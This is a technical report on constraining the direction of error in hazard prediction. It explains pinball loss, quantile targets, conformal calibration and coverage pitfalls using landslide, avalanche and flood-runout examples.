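# Constraining the direction of error, rather than its size, in hazard prediction

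## Why the direction of an error matters and how to state it

Hazard prediction estimates how large a danger will be, such as how far a landslide will travel, how high a river will rise or how toxic a dose will be. Most prediction methods try to make errors small, and they treat overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike. A one-sided error constraint limits errors in the dangerous direction, meaning errors that put people at risk, and accepts larger errors in the other direction in return. Geologists, hydrologists, toxicologists and doctors who run drug trials all use such constraints, often under different names, and some methods for overseeing AI systems have the same form.

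A house stands 300 m from the foot of a slope, and a geologist has to estimate the runout, the distance a landslide would travel over the flat ground. If the estimate is 270 m and the slide travels 320 m, it hits a house that was predicted to be safe. If the estimate is 320 m and the slide travels 270 m, the family has moved out or paid for a barrier unnecessarily. The error is 50 m in both cases, so squared error, the usual measure, is 2,500 square metres in both.

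An under-prediction is a prediction of the hazard that is lower than the actual outcome. For runout, the predicted distance is too short. For a drug, the predicted toxicity is too low, so the predicted tolerable dose is too high.

Engineers have long dealt with this by building in extra capacity. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes two forms of this "safety reserve". A safety factor is the greatest load a structure can bear without failing divided by the load its designer planned for, and a safety margin is the first load minus the second. A geologist with a best estimate of 260 m could add 80 m or multiply by 1.3 and get nearly the same result, but with a best estimate of 1,000 m the two rules give 1,080 m and 1,300 m. In the rest of this report, "margin" means the amount added to a best estimate to make under-prediction less likely, however that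 amount is chosen.

An upper bound is a value that the outcome should exceed only with a stated probability, whereas a reserve fixed by custom has no probability attached to it. The natural upper bound is a quantile, the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. For example, outcomes exceed the 90% quantile one time in ten.

### What ordinary training aims at

Suppose that if this slope fails, ten runouts are equally likely: 180, 200, 210, 220, 230, 240, 260, 290, 340 and 430 m. The mean is 260 m. The median is 235 m, with half the outcomes on either side.

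A model trained to minimise squared error aims at the mean. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, prove it in a few lines. Write Y for the outcome, m for its mean, z for any prediction and E for the average over outcomes. Multiplying out the squares leaves

E(z − Y)² − E(m − Y)² = (z − m)²

The right-hand side is never negative and is zero only when z equals m, so no other prediction does as well as m. Minimizing the average absolute error gives the median instead. If more outcomes lie above the prediction than below it, raising the prediction by a metre brings it closer to more outcomes than it moves away from. Raising it further stops helping once as many outcomes lie below the prediction as above it.

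So a perfect model trained on absolute error under-predicts half the time. With squared error, the rate depends on the shape of the distribution. In this example the model under-predicts three times in ten, and its prediction, the mean of 260 m, falls short of a house that two slides in ten would reach. Better data will not fix this, because a better model predicts values closer to the mean or median, which brings its under-prediction rate closer to these same rates.

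Scores of this kind can even rank a careless forecaster first. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and compared several forecasters. One knew the process that generated the data and predicted its true mean each day. Another predicted 0.05, almost zero, every day. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61. But the constant forecast had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the informed forecaster's absolute percentage error was about eighteen times as large. If the quantity were a flood height, a forecaster who never predicted a flood could get the better score on these last two measures. Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters in advance which loss will apply, or which feature of the distribution (mean, median, some quantile) they should report. Weather researchers nonetheless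 usually use squared error. Of 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that scored forecasts by an average error measure, Gneiting counted 58 that used it.

Forecasting a whole probability distribution instead of a single number lets anyone read off an upper quantile, but the direction of error still matters. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that several standard scores for such forecasts already treat the two sides differently, though nobody chose them for that reason. Under one popular score, the continuous ranked probability loss, a forecast with half the true variance scores better than one with double the true variance. This ranking is wrong for a hazard, because halving the variance puts the upper quantile too low. If runouts followed a bell curve centred on 260 m with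 a standard deviation of 60 m, the 90% quantile would be about 337 m. A forecaster who halved the variance would put it at 314 m, and about 18% of slides would pass that line instead of 10%. Under the logarithmic loss, the forecast with double the variance scores better in the bell-curve case. On real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, however, that loss gave a better score to forecasts shifted down than to forecasts shifted up by the same amount.

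### Charging more for one direction

The direct way to bring direction in is to charge for it. The pinball loss charges under- and over-prediction at different constant rates. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026), which applies it to forest mapping, writes it with a number τ between 0 and 1, an outcome y and a prediction ŷ:

loss = τ × (y − ŷ) when the prediction is too low

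loss = (1 − τ) × (ŷ − y) when the prediction is too high

Its worked example uses τ = 0.2, so a metre of undershoot adds 0.2 to the loss and a metre of overshoot adds 0.8. A hazard forecaster usually wants to penalise undershoot more, with τ well above 0.5. At τ = 0.5 the two penalties are equal and the loss is half the absolute error, so minimising its expected value gives the median.

The value of τ follows from the costs. Let each metre of under-prediction cost c_u and each metre of over-prediction cost c_o, and let F(q) be the probability that the runout is q or less. Raise the prediction from q by one small step. If the slide would run past q, which has probability 1 − F(q), the step saves c_u per metre. If it would not, the step adds c_o per metre. Raising the prediction pays for as long as

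c_u × (1 − F(q)) > c_o × F(q)

and stops paying when the two sides are equal, which happens at

F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The best prediction is therefore the quantile at level c_u/(c_u + c_o). If under-prediction is nine times as harmful as over-prediction, the best prediction is the 90% quantile, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The pinball loss with τ = 0.9 is the same loss scaled down. Economists have long used the quantile formula to work out how many copies a newspaper seller should stock when unsold papers are worthless.

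With the ten runouts and a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the sums look like this:

| Prediction | Slides that run further | Average shortfall | Average overshoot | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 m (median) | 5 in 10 | 38.5 m | 13.5 m | 360 |
| 260 m (mean) | 3 in 10 | 28 m | 28 m | 280 |
| 340 m (90% quantile) | 1 in 10 | 9 m | 89 m | 170 |
| 430 m (longest slide) | 0 in 10 | 0 m | 170 m | 170 |
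| 500 m | 0 in 10 | 0 m | 240 m | 240 |

Every prediction between 340 and 430 m has the same loss, 170, because there are only ten outcomes. With a smooth distribution, there would be one best value. Moving from the mean to the more cautious 90% quantile cuts the average shortfall by 19 m but adds 61 m to the average overshoot.

The costs in the formula are net costs. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) considers a user who pays C for each unit of protection and loses L for each unit of hazard left unprotected. The best level of protection is the quantile at 1 − C/L. This agrees with the earlier formula because a needed unit of protection would still have cost C, so the net cost of lacking it is L − C. Both formulas give the 90% quantile when L is ten times C and the median when L is twice C. In the second case, entering the raw 2 to 1 ratio of L to C would wrongly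 give the 67% quantile.

A constant loss per metre also describes a single house poorly. A slide that stops 5 m short of the wall does no damage, and one that goes 5 m further may kill. When the loss jumps at some point like this, the decision is whether to warn, and the same arithmetic gives the probability at which to do so. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, state the rule: if a miss causes a loss c_m and a false alarm a loss c_f, a forecaster should warn when the probability of the event reaches c_f/(c_f + c_m). They apply it to a fictitious river town. Above 3 m the river floods a causeway, and residents judge a miss about as bad as a false alarm, so the warning threshold is 50%. Above 4 m the primary school has to close, a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold falls to 25%. Above 6 m floodwater cuts off a third of the town, a miss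 is four times as bad, and the threshold is 20%.

This is the quantile rule in another form. The chance that the river passes 6 m is above 20% when the 80% quantile of its height is above 6 m. For the house at 300 m, where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Two slides in ten would reach the house, so the family should leave. The quantile rule leads to the same decision, since the 90% quantile is 340 m. In both forms, people choose the ratio rather than deriving it from data. Taggart and Wilke have the town's residents choose it, and another town could reasonably choose a different one.

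### Three demands that are easy to confuse

People who want a prediction to "err on the safe side" may want errors in the dangerous direction to count more than errors in the safe direction, to be rare, or to be small when they happen.

An asymmetric loss weights errors by direction, penalizing an error on one side more than an equal error on the other. The simplest is the pinball loss, for which the best prediction is a quantile. Others square the error or grow even faster with it, and they lead to targets other than quantiles. Any such loss trades errors on one side for errors on the other. Under the pinball loss, if the penalty for over-prediction rises so that under-prediction is penalized 4 times as heavily instead of 9 times, the best prediction drops from the 90% quantile to the 80% quantile, and the tolerated rate of under-prediction doubles from 10% to 20%.

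Limiting how often the dangerous error occurs means fixing that rate and accepting whatever consequences follow. The measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the stated bound. Training with the pinball loss at τ = 0.9 gives 90% coverage only if the model has learned the true quantile, which is the value that minimises that loss. A model can fit its training slopes closely and still set its bounds too low on new ones. To check for this, the forecaster needs a calibration set of labelled cases that are kept out of training and used only to set a margin or threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains how to turn the errors on such a set into a margin whose coverage holds on average for any model.

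The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have come in any order. If all the calibration slides happened in dry years and the new one follows record rain, the assumption fails and the stated coverage is unreliable. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the forecaster might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that with a small set, the coverage of the one bound actually in use can differ substantially from that average.

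A quantile does not limit how large the dangerous error gets. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, notes that a quantile stays the same however the distribution changes elsewhere, whereas changes in the tail generally move the mean. If the longest of the ten slides ran 2,000 m instead of 430 m, the mean would rise from 260 to 417 m. The 90% quantile would still be 340 m, so the map of a village that planned around it would not change. One slide in ten would still pass that bound, but it would overshoot by 1,660 m instead of 90 m.

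One remedy is to predict the average outcome within the worst tenth, which finance calls conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting proved that no loss function has this quantity, taken alone, as its minimiser across any reasonably broad class of distributions. A forecaster can compute it from a full distribution, but cannot train a model to predict it or rank rival forecasts of it as simply as the pinball loss allows for quantiles. This is one reason limits on frequency are much more common than limits on size.

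### The trivial answer

A method can meet any limit on under-prediction by predicting an enormous hazard everywhere. If the runout line is drawn 50 km from every slope, no slide will cross it. This is an uninformative bound, one that is safe only because it is infinite or flags everything. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states formally that the set of all possible outcomes always satisfies a coverage requirement, so coverage can only be a minimum requirement, and the methods that meet it must then be compared on the expected length of their intervals. A method can also produce uninformative bounds without being designed to do so. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a poor model leads to large conformal sets, possibly infinite ones.

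The pinball loss gives some protection against overly cautious predictions because it penalizes overshoot. In the table, a bound of 500 m has a higher loss than one of 430 m, although no slide passes either. A limit only on how often predictions fall short does not penalize overshoot, so it needs a second measure, of usefulness. This could be the average overshoot for a runout bound, the flagged area for a map, or the number of false alarms for a warning service.

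Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) observe in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* that a forecaster gets the best possible detection rate by always warning and the best possible false alarm ratio by never warning. False alarms also erode public trust in the weather service. Reporting both measures is better than reporting one, but can still encourage poor warning decisions. For its fire weather warnings, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology set annual targets of at least 0.7 for the detection rate and at most 0.4 for the false alarm ratio. Late in the year, a forecaster well above the detection target but over the false alarm limit would do best against these targets by warning only when dangerous fire weather was nearly certain. Taggart and colleagues propose deciding in advance how heavily to weigh a miss against a false alarm, so that the right probability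 for issuing a warning stays the same throughout the year.

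## How far landslides and avalanches run

The oldest statistical method for setting an upper bound on runout fits a line through past events and shifts it outward to allow for their scatter. Norwegian engineers introduced this for snow avalanches in 1980, and geologists do much the same for rock avalanches. Newer methods replace the line with a learned model and set the margin from slides held out of training. In all these methods, the choice of past events can move the bound by hundreds of metres.

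### An angle and a margin for snow

An avalanche engineer sights up from the far end of the debris to the point where the avalanche started and calls the angle of that line α. For a given drop, a smaller α means a longer runout. The engineer takes a second angle, β, in the same way from the point where the path first flattens to a slope of 10°. A map gives β before any avalanche has happened, so engineers can use it to predict α. Lied and Toppe (1989), in *Calculation of Maximum Snow-Avalanche Run-Out Distance by use of Digital Terrain Models*, give the equation that earlier Norwegian work had fitted to 206 avalanches, each the longest believed to have occurred on its path:

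α = 0.96β − 1.4°

The errors have a standard deviation of 2.3°. The Norwegian researchers tried 26 combinations of terrain measures, and β was the main predictor of α. Even funnelling the snow through a narrow channel made no detectable difference to α.

Suppose a path has β = 25° and drops 1,000 m to a flat valley floor. The equation gives α = 22.6°, and the runout, measured horizontally from the starting point, is 1,000 m divided by the tangent of that angle. Subtracting one or two standard deviations from α gives longer, more cautious runout estimates. The last column assumes the errors follow a bell curve.

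| Line | α | Runout | Distance past the foot of the slope | Avalanches that run further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 22.6° | 2,400 m | 260 m | 50% |
| One deviation out | 20.3° | 2,700 m | 560 m | 16% |
| Two deviations out | 18.0° | 3,080 m | 930 m | 2.3% |

The best estimate comes from ordinary regression, so about half of the avalanches run past it, and protection depends entirely on the margin added to it. The 90% quantile is 1.28 standard deviations beyond the estimate, at about 2,800 m. Lowering the angle in equal steps adds more distance each time, because the line of sight meets the valley floor less steeply.

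The percentages are shares of paths, not yearly probabilities. Each avalanche in the data is the longest known on its path, so 2.3% is the share of similar paths whose longest known avalanche would pass the outer line.

Lied and Toppe then fitted a new equation, which included the average steepness of the starting zone, to 113 paths in western Norway, and the standard deviation fell to 1.4°. They attributed the better fit mainly to the choice of avalanches, since all 113 had run past the 10° point and some of the earlier ones had not. With the same best estimate of 22.6°, a margin of two of these smaller standard deviations would put the outer line at about 2,780 m instead of 3,080 m. A more uniform set of past cases gives a smaller margin, which is safe only if the next avalanche resembles those cases.

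### The shape of the tail

An alternative method uses distances instead of angles. It divides the distance an avalanche ran past the 10° point by the horizontal distance from its start to that point. This runout ratio is 0.12, 0.26 and 0.44 for the three lines in the table. Researchers fit a probability curve to the ratios from many paths and read the upper bound from its tail. For a long time they usually chose the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve used for extremes such as the highest flood of each year. Its upper tail is longer than a bell curve's.

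Lied and Toppe calculated a similar ratio for 113 avalanche paths, using lengths along the path, and found a mean of 0.148 and a standard deviation of 0.092. They did not fit a curve to the ratio, but those two figures are enough to calculate how many of the 113 avalanches each curve would place beyond a given line.

| Line | Bell curve | Gumbel curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus one deviation | 18 | 16 | 15 |
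| Mean plus two deviations | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7 |

At one standard deviation beyond the mean, the bell curve slightly overpredicts how many avalanches run further. At two, where a planner might draw the edge of a safe zone, it predicts fewer than half of the seven that actually did. A count of seven would be unlikely under the bell curve but ordinary under the Gumbel curve. On a path that measures 2,000 m down to the 10° point, the 99% quantile is about 720 m past that point under the bell curve and about 870 m past it under the Gumbel curve.

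McClung and Höller (2025), in *Probabilistic Estimates of Extreme Snow Avalanche Runout Distance*, fitted 65 distributions to 738 extreme runouts in nine data sets from North America and Europe. The Gumbel curve failed a standard test of fit on five of the nine. Its skewness is fixed, whereas some of the data sets are strongly skewed towards long runouts and others are skewed towards short ones.

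The generalized extreme value and generalized logistic distributions, two curves with adjustable skew, did best, and their results were close. At the 1% level of the same test, the generalized logistic passed on all nine sets and the generalized extreme value on seven, but at the stricter 5% level each failed on three. The generalized logistic has the heavier tail in every set, so it gives a longer runout for the same probability. McClung and Höller count this in its favour, because engineers normally want a heavier tail "such that computed runout distances are not too short". This one-sided rule is a sensible way to choose between nearly tied models, but a planner cannot learn from it how much protection the choice has added.

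Using a heavy-tailed distribution does not correct for records that are too short. Most of these runouts have a return period of about 100 years, meaning that an avalanche reaches that far about once a century on average. If such avalanches occur independently, the chance of seeing at least one in L years is 1 − e^(−L/100), which is 39% for 50 years and 63% for 100 years. On a path with only 50 years of records, the longest known avalanche is therefore probably shorter than the 100-year one. A regression on such records would err in the dangerous direction by underestimating runout, so researchers also look for damage to old trees further out.

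How far avalanches run also varies by region. In the six data sets that McClung and Höller's predecessors collected without limiting path height, the median distance past the 10° point ranges from 140 m to 295 m.

### Rock avalanches and the choice of past cases

The choice of past cases matters even more for rock avalanches, which are rarer and more varied. Geologists describe their reach with the ratio H/L, where H is the drop from the top of the source to the far end of the debris and L is the horizontal distance between those points. H/L is the tangent of the angle that avalanche engineers call α, so a low value again means a long runout. Larger rock avalanches tend to have lower values.

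Mitchell, McDougall and colleagues (2018), in *New empirical-statistical tools for the analysis of rock avalanche runout*, gathered 48 cases from western Canada and combined them with older collections to make 230. They fitted lines of the form

log₁₀(H/L) = m × log₁₀(V) + b

where V is the volume in millions of cubic metres. For the Canadian cases m is −0.102 and b is −0.520. For all the cases together m is −0.129 and b is −0.359.

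Mitchell and colleagues estimate the exceedance probability, the chance that debris reaches or passes a given point, by treating the scatter of past events around the line as the uncertainty about one future event. If the errors in log₁₀(H/L) follow a bell curve, each probability corresponds to a value of H/L. Their software calculates H/L at successive points down a path, as if the debris stopped at each, and marks where those values occur. For a hypothetical 2 million m³ rock avalanche in British Columbia, the 5% point was about 6,300 m down the path. The software gives probabilities only as ranges, such as 1% to 5%, to avoid implying more precision than a screening tool has.

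For the same volume of 2 million m³, the best estimate depends heavily on which past cases are used. The last column assumes a drop of 1,000 m.

| Past cases | Number | H/L | Runout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 26 | 0.55 | 1,800 m |
| Switzerland | 58 | 0.52 | 1,930 m |
| China | 38 | 0.45 | 2,210 m |
| All data | 230 | 0.40 | 2,500 m |
| Western Canada | 48 | 0.28 | 3,550 m |

By a rough calculation, switching to the Canadian cases raises the runout estimate about as much as adding a margin of one standard deviation to the line through all 230 cases. That line explains 40% of the variance in log₁₀(H/L). The volumes of the 230 cases range from 0.1 to 20,000 million m³, so a standard deviation of about 1 for log₁₀(V) is a reasonable guess. The scatter around the line then has a standard deviation of 0.129 × √(0.6/0.4), or about 0.16. A margin of that size multiplies the runout by 1.44, which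 raises the estimate from 2,500 m to about 3,600 m. The Canadian cases give 3,550 m with no margin.

In their other example, Mitchell and colleagues calculated how large a rock avalanche would have to be to have a 25% chance of reaching a fixed point on its path. They got 27 million m³ from the Canadian cases and 100 million m³ from the combined cases. If the unstable slope above held 50 million m³, a geologist using the Canadian data would treat the threat to that point as credible, while one using the combined data could dismiss it.

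More data does not always make a bound safer. The pooled line draws on nearly five times as many cases, but many come from places where rock avalanches seem to travel less far. The differences may be due to geology and terrain, to how each researcher measured volume and distance, or to the range of sizes in each set. Mitchell and colleagues do not settle which. They also left out rock avalanches that crossed glaciers, which travel distinctly further, so a bound from their data would be too short for a slope above a glacier. *Empirical relationships to estimate the probability of runout exceedance* deals with this by plotting different kinds of landslide separately, with further plots for glacier-covered ground and for earthquake and rainfall triggers. The method is meant for regional surveys and early site assessments.

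Another approach is to have an expert weight past cases by their similarity to the new slope. Aaron, McDougall and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic prediction of rock avalanche runout using a numerical model*, fitted a physical simulation to 31 past rock avalanches and estimated the friction that best reproduced each one. For a new slope that would send debris over sediment, an expert weights each comparable case, and the simulation then runs many times with friction values drawn according to those weights.

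They tried this on the Frank Slide, which fell in Alberta in 1903, and gave zero weight to five past events that had turned into debris avalanches or debris flows, because the ground at Frank was open. All the weightings they tried gave a significant probability to the distance the slide actually ran. The weightings differed mainly in precision, and expert judgement can narrow the forecast. But debris flows often travel far, so excluding them tends to shorten the forecast's upper tail. If the expert is wrong about the next slope, the error will be in the dangerous direction, towards too short a distance. Aaron and colleagues warn that forecasts from their collection as a whole may instead overestimate the distance, because its cases are on average more mobile than those in two of the older collections.

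### Setting the margin from held-out slides

All these margins rely on an assumed curve for the errors. Split conformal prediction replaces the curve with a ranking of actual errors on slides that the model has not seen. For a one-sided bound on runout it works as follows:

1. Divide the past slides at random into a training set and a calibration set of n slides.
2. On the training set, fit a model Q(x) that predicts the 90% quantile of runout from the measurements x of a slope, usually by minimising the pinball loss.
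3. For each calibration slide, compute the score y − Q(x), where y is the actual runout. A score of 30 m means that the slide ran 30 m past the predicted quantile.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the tolerated rate of under-prediction, not the avalanche angle, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new slope, add that score to Q(x).

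With 19 calibration slides and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are −5, 20 and 65 m, the 18th smallest is 20 m, so a slope with a predicted quantile of 300 m gets an upper bound of 320 m. If the model had been too cautious, the 18th score would have been negative and the bound would have been below 300 m.

Under exchangeability, the new slide's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 scores, so it is no higher than the 18th-lowest calibration score with probability at least 18/20. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, prove the general result and show that, when no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). With 19 calibration slides, coverage is then between 90% and 95%.

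The "+ 1" in the rank accounts for the new slide, but it makes a finite bound impossible when there are too few calibration slides. With eight, the rank for a 90% bound is 9 × 0.9, which rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth score. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles this by adding a made-up score of infinity to the list, so the bound is infinite and uninformative. A finite 90% bound needs at least nine calibration slides, a 95% bound at least 19 and a 99% bound at least 99.

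The basic form of split conformal prediction starts from a model of the mean, ranks the absolute errors and adds the same distance on both sides of every prediction. This suits landslides badly, because a 40 m margin is excessive for a slip that travels 30 m and may be too little for one that travels 900 m. Conformalized quantile regression instead uses a quantile model, which lets the width vary from slope to slope, and uses the calibration set only to correct that width. On simulated data with uneven scatter, Romano and colleagues found that both versions covered about 91% of outcomes, but the intervals averaged 1.99 units long with the quantile model and 2.91 with the basic form.

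In both versions, a poor model widens the intervals, but the guarantee still holds. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (Hong and Nasreddine, 2026) traces the use of ranked data for prediction intervals to work by Wilks in 1941.

### What a two-sided interval leaves open

Most software and most published results use two-sided intervals. Standard conformalized quantile regression fits a low quantile and a high quantile, say 5% and 95%. It scores each calibration slide by the larger of two distances, how far the slide fell short of the low quantile and how far it passed the high one. It then moves both ends of the interval by the same amount.

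The 90% interval guarantees that at most 10% of slides fall outside it, but not how many fall on each side. Out of 1,000 slides, 50 might stop short of the interval and 50 run past it, or five might stop short and 95 run past. Romano and colleagues note that the errors can spread "arbitrarily over the left and right tails". A planner who treats the top of a 90% interval as a 95% upper bound is assuming an even split, which is not guaranteed. The upper end alone is guaranteed to hold for only 90% of slides.

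A prediction interval for runout is quite likely to miss more slides that run past it than slides that stop short of it, which is the dangerous direction. A slide cannot travel less than zero, so it can stop short of the low quantile by only a limited distance, but it can run past the high quantile by hundreds of metres. Widening the interval by 20 m at each end could therefore take in most of the slides that stopped short and still leave out many that ran long.

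Romano and colleagues also suggest a remedy, ranking the errors on each side separately and choosing an error rate for each. Someone who needs only an upper bound can drop the lower one and allow the full 10% of runouts to exceed the upper bound, which is the one-sided procedure described earlier.

### Average coverage and the longest slides

Meng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Run-Out Risk Prediction of Rainfall-Induced Landslides*, applied conformalized quantile regression to 10,158 landslides, predicting runout from the elevation difference, the area and volume of the source, and the average slope. Before calibration, the model's 90% intervals contained only 81.3% of the runouts, so they missed almost twice as often as intended. Calibration raised coverage to 90.3% for these intervals and from 87.6% to 95.3% for the 95% intervals. Because the intervals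 are two-sided, these figures do not show how many of the remaining misses were slides that ran past the upper limit.

Meng and colleagues also report the recall of the upper bound at the 95% level, which was 0.974 for runouts over 300 m and 0.900 for runouts over 500 m. If recall has its usual meaning, the share of true cases that a method flags, then 90% of the slides that ran more than 500 m had an upper bound above 500 m.

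Recall in this sense is easier to achieve than coverage. A slide that ran 900 m counts as found if its bound was 510 m, even though the bound was 390 m too short. A slide over 500 m counts as missed if its bound was below 500 m, so every missed slide ran past its bound. The bound therefore failed for at least one in ten of the slides over 500 m, and possibly for many more. A 95% upper bound should fail for only one slide in 20 overall.

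Under-predictions are, by definition, slides that ran further than predicted, so they cluster among the longest slides even when the bound is perfect. This clustering therefore does not prove that the model is badly calibrated. Of the ten runouts in the earlier example, only the 430 m slide exceeded the 90% quantile of 340 m, so coverage is 90% overall but zero among slides over 400 m. A fairer test groups slopes by something known beforehand, such as the size of the unstable area, and checks coverage within each group.

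Conformal prediction does not guarantee the result of that test, because it guarantees only average coverage over all the slopes that might come up, and large slopes are a small part of that average. If 950 of 1,000 slopes are small and 50 are large, a bound that holds for 893 small slopes and seven large ones has 90% coverage, but it fails on 43 of the 50 slopes where a failure would matter most.

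The actual data are even more lopsided. *Cluster-Aware Prediction of Rainfall-Induced Landslide Run-Out Distance* (2026) uses an almost identical set of 10,159 landslides with the same four measurements, and most of the runouts are under 300 m. It sorts the slides into four groups by their measurements, and one group, made up of rare, large events, has only 60 members, or 0.6% of the total. A bound that failed for all 60 could still have 99.4% coverage overall. The predictions for this group also scatter more than those for the other three.

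*Extreme Conformal Prediction* notes that a more accurate quantile model brings coverage on individual kinds of slope closer to the average. But a model has the fewest examples to learn from for large slides. The alternative is to calibrate on large slides alone, which gives them their own guarantee as long as the new slope is exchangeable with the others in the group. If 20 of the 60 large slides go into a calibration set, the 90% bound uses the second-highest of their 20 scores, the 95% bound uses the highest, and the 99% bound is infinite. To get a finite 99% bound for large slides from these records, a planner would have to assume something about the shape of the tail.

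H, by far the most important predictor in the 10,159-slide data, is the drop from the top of the source to the far end of the debris, so it can't be measured until the slide has stopped. *Cluster-Aware Prediction of Rainfall-Induced Landslide Run-Out Distance* therefore describes its method as a way to characterise past slides, not to forecast new ones. Meng and colleagues' model also relies heavily on an elevation difference. If they measured it in the same way, their coverage figures are for predictions that used an input known only after the slide had stopped. The angle β in the avalanche equation avoids this problem because it depends only on the terrain.

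A forecaster who doesn't know the drop, H, in advance could use Mitchell and colleagues' procedure. The forecaster would treat each point down the path as a possible end of the debris, calculate the H for that point, and keep the point if its distance is within the calibrated bound for that H. The true end point is among those kept whenever the bound holds for the true H, so the furthest point kept is a valid upper bound with the same coverage. This bound may be much longer than the published accuracy suggests, because the forecaster doesn't know the drop.

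### Whether neural emulators report direction

Physical simulations avoid some of these problems because they follow the debris over the real terrain, but they are slow. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks to imitate them. Nava, Chen and Van Wyk de Vries (2025), in *Neural emulation of gravity-driven geohazard runout*, trained such an emulator on simulated slides from mountain regions around the world. It takes 0.04 seconds per slide, compared with 10 to 200 seconds for the simulation. On 9,279 test simulations, the average error in the maximum runout was about 40 m, counting overestimates and underestimates alike.

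The mean predicted runout was 26.05 grid cells and the mean simulated runout was 25.96. With 30 m cells, the emulator therefore overpredicted runout by about 3 m on average. This rules out a large overall bias but doesn't show how often the simulated slide went further than predicted, which could easily be half the time if the errors were balanced around zero. The training loss was not designed to produce cautious predictions either. It penalizes errors in debris thickness inside the true footprint and adds a smaller penalty, with a weight of 0.1, for debris predicted outside it. Nava and colleagues included this second penalty to keep deposits within the footprint, but it discourages the kind of error that a cautious map would allow.

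Nava and colleagues also use the fast emulator to map the probability that debris reaches each point, based on 1,024 runs with different volumes, densities and material strengths. A planner could draw a 10% line on such a map. The line's accuracy would depend on the ranges chosen for those inputs and on the accuracy of the simulation, because the emulator was tested against the simulation and not against real landslides.

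*A physics-constrained emulator for time-discretised landslide runout modelling* (Chen, Nava and colleagues, 2026) reports some signed errors. The emulator moves the slide forward one second at a time and feeds each result back in as the next input. The mapped errors were mostly negative, meaning the emulator predicted too little debris or too low a speed. After the slide's initial acceleration, the largest errors were near the front, which determines the runout.

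A first version of the emulator, trained without physical constraints, lost an average of 2,130 m³ per step, or about 0.2%, from a slide of 1 million m³. At that rate, it would lose almost a quarter of the debris over 110 steps. In the full run that Chen and colleagues show, the losses grew, and only about a third of the volume was left at the end. The slide also ran out of energy about 20 seconds too early. An emulator with this fault would tend to predict runouts that are too short, even though its error at each step is small.

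Chen and colleagues corrected this by adding penalties for any mismatch in total volume and total kinetic energy. The average volume error per step changed from −2,130 m³ to +36 m³, and the error in maximum speed shrank from −0.043 to −0.025 m/s. The penalties apply equally to overestimates and underestimates, so they remove most of a harmful bias without adding a safety margin. Chen and colleagues describe the final runout distance in their example as highly accurate but do not give its signed error.

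Studies of real events can also measure the size of errors without their direction. *Source–path–endpoint geohazard-chain runout prediction data for southeastern Tibet* (Zhang, 2026) contains predictions for 591 events, 83 of which were held out for testing. The listed measures are average and median absolute error, root mean square error, the share of runouts predicted to within 10% and the share of end points predicted to within 250 m. All of them treat a prediction 200 m too short the same as one 200 m too long.

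Zhang's files include the individual predictions, so anyone can subtract the predicted runout from the observed one and count how many of the 83 events went further than predicted. These differences are also the scores for a one-sided conformal bound. With 83 events and a tolerated under-prediction rate of 10%, the margin to add to each prediction is the 76th smallest score. The ranking has to use one score per event, even though the data contain 267,045 records of individual steps along the paths. Steps from the same event are correlated, so treating them as separate cases would greatly overstate the size of the calibration set.

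## River flood peaks and losses that punish under-prediction

Hydrologists usually train river-flow models to minimise squared error, and these models tend to under-predict the largest floods. *The need for uncertainty* (Baste, Lerch and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the shortfall can be, using a standard neural network trained on 196 Swiss catchments, the areas of land that drain to a river gauge. The network predicts each day's flow from rainfall, temperature, sunshine and 22 fixed features of the catchment. Flow is given in millimetres a day, the depth of the water if spread evenly over the catchment, so it can be compared directly with rainfall.

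The network does well on most days. But it under-predicted about 94% of the 1,233 highest flows in the 20-year test period (the top 0.1%), and the average shortfall was 21 mm a day. It never predicted more than 72 mm a day, while the largest flood reached about 180 mm. Even a perfect model would under-predict many of these flows, as with the longest landslides, but the shortfall is just as dangerous for a town on the river.

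### Why the peaks come out too low

Similar rainfall can produce very different floods, depending on the season, how wet the soil is and how much snow is on the ground. In the Swiss training data, about 100 mm of rain fell in a day 27 times, and only six of those days brought a flood above 40 mm a day. Suppose the six floods were all 60 mm, the other 21 storms produced flows of 20 mm, and the network cannot tell them apart in advance. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean, 29 mm, which is 9 mm too high for the ordinary storms and 31 mm too low for every flood. Better inputs, such as soil moisture measurements, would reduce the shortfall by helping the network tell the storms apart.

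*AIFL* (2026), which describes a global streamflow model, reports a milder version of the same bias and attributes it to squared error. The model's 10-year and 20-year flood flows average about 90% of the observed ones. Its warnings compare each forecast with the model's own flood levels instead of the observed ones, so a consistent bias cancels out. However, the predicted flows are still too low to use for deciding how high to build a flood wall.

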